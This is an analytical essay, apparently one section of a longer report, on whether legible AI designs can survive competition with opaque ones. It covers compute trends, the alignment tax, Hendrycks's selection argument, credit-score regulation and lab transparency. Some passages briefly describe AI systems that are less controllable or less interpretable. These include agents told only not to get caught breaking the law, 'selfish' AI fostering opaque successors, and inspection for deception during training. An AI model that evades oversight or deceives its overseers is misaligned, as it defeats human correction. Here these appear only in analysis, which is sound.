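Some later evidence supports him. Waymo still uses maps and named intermediate results, and learned weather models do worst on the strongest storms, which are rare. But developers have also found ways around the shortage of data. Apple trained its planner in simulation, and TabFM learned to handle small tables by training on artificial ones. People designed the simulator and the program that generates the tables, so training still relies on some human knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't make the finished network easier to understand.

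The trade-off is also less strict than Welling's account implies. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues that a model can be flexible without having higher variance. He says very large networks can represent almost any pattern but tend to learn simple ones, so making a model bigger may stop it from fitting noise. If he is right, people will need to supply their own assumptions less often than Welling expected, and the ball's parabola will be a poor guide to how large networks behave.

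### Marcus on hybrids

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat about Cyc, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he pointed out that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law, and may not hold forever. He suspected that deep learning was already approaching its limits. Hand-written programs had recently beaten neural networks in a competition to play NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, with a median score almost three times as high.

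His point about induction was sound, but his suspicion about the timing was wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

Hybrids have a better record. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that wrote most of its proofs in Lean. General language models reached gold-medal standard a year later with proofs in ordinary English. But language models now routinely write and run programs, and the most important new proofs often come with a version in Lean. These systems are hybrids in Marcus's sense, although their symbols no longer encode knowledge entered by hand. The network writes the program or proof itself, so the system benefits from more computation and part of its work remains readable.

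*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* makes a related point about cost. In 2025 Sapient reported that a network with 27 million parameters scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, beating some much larger general models. A small specialized design can be the best choice for one task and may run on a phone. But it isn't necessarily legible, since nobody can read 27 million learned parameters.

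### Sutton on language models

Sutton isn't sure that large language models are an example of the bitter lesson, though many people cite it as a reason to build larger ones. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which he said would be another instance of the lesson.

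Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what people would say in a situation, not what will happen if it acts. An agent with a goal can try something and find out whether it worked, so it can produce as much new data as it has time to collect. Human text is limited, and The Next Web (2026), reporting on a later interview with Sutton, cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will have used all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032.

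*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) agrees that language models depend on the scale of human data as well as on computation. It distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. In slides on the same question, Rogers (2026) asks why, if computation is the answer, developers also have to increase data and adjust its mix to do well on benchmarks. This is a good objection to the hard reading but a weaker one to the soft reading, since nobody tells the model which facts to take from the text or how to store them.

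Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for an agent that then learns from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but always has been in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Trask answers in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that throwing away what evolution and culture have already learned would waste an enormous amount of computation. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms but still thought imitation and experience complement each other.

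So far, events favour Patel. The leading systems still begin with human text and then learn by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with this training. Sutton can reply that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of assumptions without observing the world. Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports that Sutton was disappointed by the past eight years' focus on human data and expects that in another eight years learning from experience will be as widely accepted as language models are now.

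Developers also train models on synthetic data, text that other models wrote. In August 2026 Sutton called this "a big mistake", partly because someone has to decide what to generate, which brings human judgement back in. The research is less discouraging. According to The Next Web, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output, but Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this doesn't happen if developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it.

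### What learning from experience would do to legibility

If Sutton is right, language models will be the next major systems to lose, and the cause will be the human knowledge in them, even though nobody can read their parameters. That would be further evidence for the bitter lesson. But it would also show that a system can lose this way without being legible, which would make legibility a less convincing explanation of the earlier defeats.

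The winner would probably still be harder to understand. Language models can write out their reasoning in English because they learned from text people wrote. An agent that learned only from its own actions and observations might have no words for its concepts. Sutton is working on such a design, called OaK ("options and knowledge"). *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026) reports Sutton's view that the agent should have complete control over which subproblems it sets itself. Natural language autoencoders and Guide Labs' concept layer both rely on a language model's knowledge of human concepts, so they might not help much with concepts no person has had.

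Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which every component keeps learning and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. An explanation of the agent that was correct when researchers checked it could be out of date a week later, and copies of the agent in two offices would gradually become different systems. Most current interpretability research is on networks with fixed parameters.

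In other respects an agent of this kind might be easier to follow. Sutton describes four parts: one chooses actions, one estimates how well things are going, one works out the current situation and one predicts what an action will lead to. If engineers could read those predictions, they could compare them with what happened. People would also write down the reward, whereas nobody can point to where a language model's aims are stored. So the overall procedure and the purpose of each main part could be clearer than in a language model, though the contents of the parts might be less clear. This is speculative because, according to Hu, Sutton admits he can't build the complete design yet.

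Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the pair's new company, Oak Lab, as aiming to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. A system that size would be at least as hard for people to survey in full as today's language models.

Sutton told Patel that the Bitter Lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and needn't apply to the next 70 years. Patel had suggested a reason it might not. He argued that hand-built knowledge lost partly because expert labour stayed scarce while computation became cheap, but that once AI systems can do the work of experts, the supply of expertise will grow with computation. A project like Cyc, which took 2,000 person-years, might then take weeks. Sutton wasn't persuaded, and pointed out that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by giving up human knowledge. His example concerns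 a game in which an agent can get unlimited experience, so it doesn't settle what would happen in fields where experience is hard to get. Patel's argument supports hand-built systems more than legible ones, because a person still couldn't survey tens of millions of rules that an AI had written.

### Will computation keep getting cheaper?

Sutton's explanation depends on the price of computation, but the usual figures measure its quantity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023.

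Most of that growth comes from spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar was improving by about 30% a year. If that rate still holds, spending on chips must have nearly doubled each year to produce 2.5-fold growth (2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a recent example, in which the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. The average chip was therefore only about 20% more powerful, and the rest of the increase came from selling more chips.

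Spending can't double every year indefinitely. If the amount of computation that developers buy each year grew 2.5-fold annually, it would be about 9,500 times as large after ten years. If spending levelled off and only the price of computation fell, the amount would be about 14 times as large.

Brooks was therefore right that falling prices alone would not sustain the earlier pace. But he also cited reports that the doubling time for a single chip was going from one year to twenty, and improvement in performance per dollar has not slowed nearly that much. Nielsen guessed that computation per unit cost might still improve a million-fold over the next few decades. At 30% a year that would take about 53 years, so his guess looks somewhat optimistic but not absurd.

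If growth in available compute slowed, hand-built parts would stay useful for longer before learned ones replaced them. But a legible system that needs three times the compute of an opaque one would take longer to match its results. The delay is about 14 months when compute grows 2.5-fold a year and over four years when it grows 30% a year. A slowdown also would not make the systems that have already lost competitive again, because the models that beat them would still exist.

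### Do better algorithms weaken the lesson?

Better methods have contributed at least as much to recent progress as more computation has. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model released three years earlier.

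Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put the scores of many models on a single scale and compared them with the compute used in training. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. Over three years that would be a factor of 216, far more than the fivefold increase in raw compute. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 and Claude come from different companies. Kaplan also says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. If Ho and colleagues relied on such estimates, they may have attributed some gains to compute that came from algorithms.

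Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of a threefold improvement a year up to 2023, and calculates a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year for models from 2023 to 2025. One reader objected that a few very compute-inefficient models, such as Grok 3, account for most of that result, because almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of overall progress.

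These findings are strong evidence against the hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need. Whether they also count against Sutton's own claim depends on what the new algorithms do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grows with more compute. Sutton recommended methods that gain from compute in this way, and training by trial and error is also consistent with his advice. Improvements in data fit his advice less well, since developers often get them by deciding which texts are worth learning from or by paying experts to write examples.

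Better algorithms may depend on computation, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this dependence in their model of how long a task AI can complete, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. But they assume in their derivation that task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, whereas Epoch AI reports that growth in task length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Growth in chip sales was slowing by then, so the link between compute and algorithms may be looser than in their model.

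Algorithmic progress could also shorten the time by which legible designs trail. With the price of computation halving every two years, a system that needs three times the compute trails by about three years, and OpenAI's sparse networks trail by 13 to 20 years. If algorithms also become six times as efficient each year, and legible designs benefit equally, the effective compute that a fixed budget buys grows about 8.5-fold each year. The three-year delay then shrinks to about six months, and the delay for OpenAI's sparse networks shrinks to between two and three and a quarter years.

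The opaque system would still be ahead at any moment, by the same multiple of compute. The calculation also depends on whether improvements to opaque systems carry over to transparent ones. Guide Labs put its concept layer on top of an ordinary transformer, so most advances in training transformers should help it. Sparse networks, which are harder to train and poorly suited to current chips, may benefit much less.

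## Whether competition selects for performance alone

The fifth premise is that developers choose among designs by performance alone. If other things matter too, a legible design that performs worse could stay in use because buyers want to know how it reaches its results, or because a regulator requires legibility.

### What a design needs in order to compete

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. A design is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could build it without losing that lead entirely. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same distinction but calls training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

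A design can be competitive in training cost but not in what it can do, or the reverse. In Microscope AI, one of the proposals Hubinger reviews, developers train a network to make predictions, then study its insides and act on what they learn. Training it might cost no more than training any other network, but a company that wants software to answer its customers' emails couldn't use it. OpenAI's sparse networks, which need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, are currently uncompetitive in both respects.

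Requiring legibility can also slow training. In some of Hubinger's proposals, an overseer inspects a network during training for signs of deception. If training rarely produces networks transparent enough to pass the inspection, developers may never get a usable one within their budget.

Alignment researchers use the term *alignment tax* for what developers give up by choosing a safer design. Paul Christiano (2020), in his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, applied it to insisting on AI that tries to do what people want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to the August 2019 version of that talk, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system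 makes it useless. Christiano's two remedies apply equally to the disadvantages of legible designs: developers can become willing to accept them, or researchers can reduce them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could be below zero.

How large an alignment tax a developer can accept depends on the customer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote it, separates lost performance from development costs and from delays before release. He measures lost performance by the extra compute a system needs at each use to make up for it. A system that always has to write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

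Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a commercial language model, because customers can easily switch suppliers. More people adopted the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards, though he notes that they also differed in other ways. But in his other example, OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For alignment research, where the system doesn't have to compete for customers, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

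### How a compute cost becomes a delay

Suppose that the effective compute available to developers, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows *g*-fold a year. A legible design that needs *k* times as much of it will match today's opaque system after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *k*. So

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

By the previous section's estimates, a fixed budget buys about 8.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. Developers' budgets have also been growing, so a tenfold yearly increase is a reasonable round figure.

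| Compute the legible design needs | Delay if *g* = 10 | Delay if *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as much | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2 times | 4 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 3 years | 6.3 years |

The formula leaves out costs that recur with every use. If legibility adds 10% to the cost of training, the system comes out about two weeks late, which few customers would notice. If it adds 10% to the cost of running the system, every answer costs more for as long as the system is on sale. Leike thought this kind of tax could drive customers away.

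The formula also assumes that *k* stays the same as systems grow. In the earlier example of slower improvement, with exponents of 0.3 and 0.2, the legible system needs *C*^1.5 units of compute to match an opaque one with *C*. If both start with one unit and compute grows tenfold a year, the legible system takes 15 years to reach the performance the opaque one reaches in ten, and the delay grows by six months every year.

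A rival may also use its lead to pull further ahead. Suppose the leader's AI systems speed up its research so much that its effective compute grows 12-fold a year, while everyone else's grows tenfold. The delay then lengthens by about a month each year. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list other benefits of being first, such as patents, early access to scarce talent and hardware, and customers who would find it hard to leave. But they warn that these benefits don't always exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think they often do better, in which case a four-month delay would hardly matter.

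### Hendrycks's selection argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and states favours AI systems that people control less. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because they differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

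He appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If every system is either legible or opaque, and its successors are always of the same kind, the equation reduces to

$$\text{change in } p = \frac{p(1-p)(w_L - w_O)}{\bar w}$$

Here *p* is the share of systems that are legible, *w*_L and *w*_O are the average numbers of successors that legible and opaque systems leave, and *w̄* is the average for all systems. If half the systems are legible and the opaque ones leave 10% more successors, the legible share falls to 47.6% after one generation and to less than 1% after 50.

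Performance affects the result of this equation only indirectly, through the number of successors a system leaves. A weaker legible system can leave more successors than a stronger opaque one if enough buyers or regulators insist on legibility. Hendrycks therefore also has to show that too few of them do.

Hendrycks supports this mainly with history. Programs like Deep Blue had explicit rules that people could inspect, and their separate components had known functions. Developers then moved from rules to hand-designed features, to learned features, and finally to features learned without human labels, and people had less oversight at each step. Hendrycks grants that there are economic incentives to make AI safer but says the desire for performance outweighs them. He expects performance to outweigh safety in AI agents too. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than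 one told never to break it, so he thinks the less scrupulous company will tend to win.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the argument to interpretability. It calls an AI system "selfish" if it helps people build successors that are more intelligent but happen to be less interpretable, because people then have less control. "Selfish" here means spreading at people's expense, whether or not the system intends to.

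Hendrycks is right about the general direction of the history. But buyers seldom had the option of a legible learned system, so the history is weak evidence of how much they would have paid for one.

### Breeding, aviation and nuclear power

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for docility, though they can also select for aggression. Developers can likewise look ahead and choose the traits they want, even in a fiercely competitive market.

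Their evidence is that competition didn't stop flying and nuclear power from becoming much safer. Passengers wanted safe flights, governments set standards, and companies paid heavily for failures. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious lapses in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactor designs also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that companies competing to build cheap reactors would neglect safety.

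Boudry and Friederich admit that engineers understand aircraft and reactors far better than they understand neural networks, but answer that people have managed opaque technology before. Farmers bred crops without knowing about DNA, though this sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. This is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but it doesn't help the case for legible designs. If people can select for good behaviour without understanding what produces it, competition could lead to AI that is both safe and opaque.

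Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that whether AI turns selfish depends on which traits help a system spread and on who does the copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. A government can demand transparent designs only while people still decide which systems to copy.

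The comparison with aviation has another weakness. Passengers can find out how often an airline crashes, but Askell and colleagues point out that buyers of AI often can't judge how risky a system is, partly because a neural network's decisions are hard to explain. Buyers then have no reason to pay more for a safer system. A legible design might help if it let outsiders check the developer's claims about it.

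Askell and colleagues also describe a collective action problem, in which all developers might prefer to take more care but be unwilling to do so alone. A rule that imposed the same 10% cost on every developer would remove most of this difficulty, because no developer could undercut the others by avoiding the cost.

### Credit scores

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced a score in March 2026 that is much easier to understand. PwC Legal says the new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 data points. Someone with no record of payment problems receives 264 of a maximum 999 points. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that people can calculate their own scores. According to SCHUFA, individuals and companies see the same score for the first time.

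The change came after legal pressure. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. SCHUFA's entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2026), describes a February 2024 draft law that called for more transparent scoring.

Companies have been slower to change. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* says about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have adopted the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, so rules meant to keep out unreliable models also delay the switch to a transparent one.

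This is weaker evidence against the fifth premise than it first appears. The older scores were secret, but SCHUFA has said it calculated them with logistic regression, a standard kind of weighted formula. The new score therefore didn't replace a neural network. The adoption figures also don't show how well the new score predicts who will repay.

People may still find a score arbitrary even if they can calculate it. Germany's federation of consumer organizations, vzbv (2026), quotes someone whose rating fell to "good" for no reason they could see and who called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

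### Whether an added explanation is enough

Other rules on credit allow opaque models if the explanations for their decisions are good enough. A US lender that rejects an applicant has to give the main specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex to explain. It also said that lenders who use after-the-fact explanations must be able to confirm that those explanations are accurate.

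The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company can test the effect of different data on an opaque model by changing the inputs and running it again.

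The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include credit-scoring systems and many medical devices, to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. It doesn't prohibit neural networks. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

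In medicine, regulators rely more on clinical evidence than on legible designs. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for medical imaging. An early one, IDx-DR, screens for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. In its main trial it detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of patients without the disease. Its design is partly legible, because it has separate detectors for known signs such as small haemorrhages, but the authorization depended on its performance in the trial.

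Opaque designs are much harder to get approved for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airliners, developers of the most critical software must trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters to requirements. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency proposed guidance for machine learning, so approval may become easier.

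Developers can still use a lot of computation within such rules. For ACAS X, which warns pilots about possible collisions, engineers specified how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be. A program then computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in large tables. People didn't write the entries, but they can look up any of them and test the advice in simulations.

### Rivalry between states

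Armed forces say they need AI systems their own people can understand, even though military rivals might seem the least likely to give up performance for legibility. From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded work on models that soldiers could understand and trust to the right degree, without much loss of accuracy. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires controls that trained operators can readily understand.

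These documents call for understandable controls and procedures, which an opaque network can have. The Pentagon has also changed its priorities. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, much as Hendrycks would expect.

An unreliable weapon can harm the side that uses it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and a later Pentagon review found that crews had been trained to trust the software. Patriot used explicit rules rather than a neural network, so the case also shows that such rules don't guarantee reliability.

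In war, unlike in most commercial settings, an opponent will look for inputs that make the system fail. Engineers who understand a system may find its weaknesses first, but so may an enemy who steals a legible design. A state could reasonably choose whichever system did better in realistic tests against people trying to fool it. A few months' delay in training might matter less to an army than to a software company, since weapons often take years to develop and deploy. The same delay could be serious in intelligence work or cyberattacks, where a new model can be useful within days.

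### What leading laboratories pay for

AI companies already spend money on some kinds of transparency. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based partly on its interpretability tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to give six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access like that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

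These arrangements have had some effect. In November METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was accelerating. But competition still limited what outsiders could learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing that acceleration, saying it could help other developers move faster.

Competition can also push companies to reveal more. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries.

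Leading developers pay for monitors and outside assessors, so they don't care about performance alone. But this spending is poor evidence that they would accept a weaker model in order to have a transparent one, because monitors and assessors don't change the model's design or require developers to give up much capability.

### Whether legible designs vanish, survive or prevail

Legible designs are most likely to disappear where designs compete on a single measure of performance and nobody rewards an explanation. Legible evaluation functions have largely disappeared from top chess engines because tournaments reward only results.

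Transparent designs can survive in niches where a rule or a buyer requires them, as in aircraft software. Even a valuable niche may shrink, however. If regulators come to accept tests or added explanations instead of a readable design, makers of transparent systems lose their protection from opaque competitors.

To prevail more widely, legible designs would have to make systems more reliable, and buyers would have to value that reliability. Suppose an opaque system costs $1 per case and makes an undetected error in one case out of 10,000. A legible one costs $2, but because people can inspect it, they find half of those errors. If each error causes a loss of *L* dollars, the legible system is cheaper overall when

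$$2 + \frac{L}{20{,}000} < 1 + \frac{L}{10{,}000}, \quad\text{so}\quad L > 20{,}000$$

A wrong diagnosis or a faulty bank transfer could cost someone $20,000, unlike a bad film recommendation. A legible design that helps people catch such errors would fit Hubinger's definition of performance competitiveness, which depends on whether a system can do the work people want. Google's scheduling rule is a small example, since the company valued being able to debug and predict it. But if tests and monitors could catch the same errors in the opaque system for less than a dollar a case, the buyer would have no financial reason to choose the legible one.
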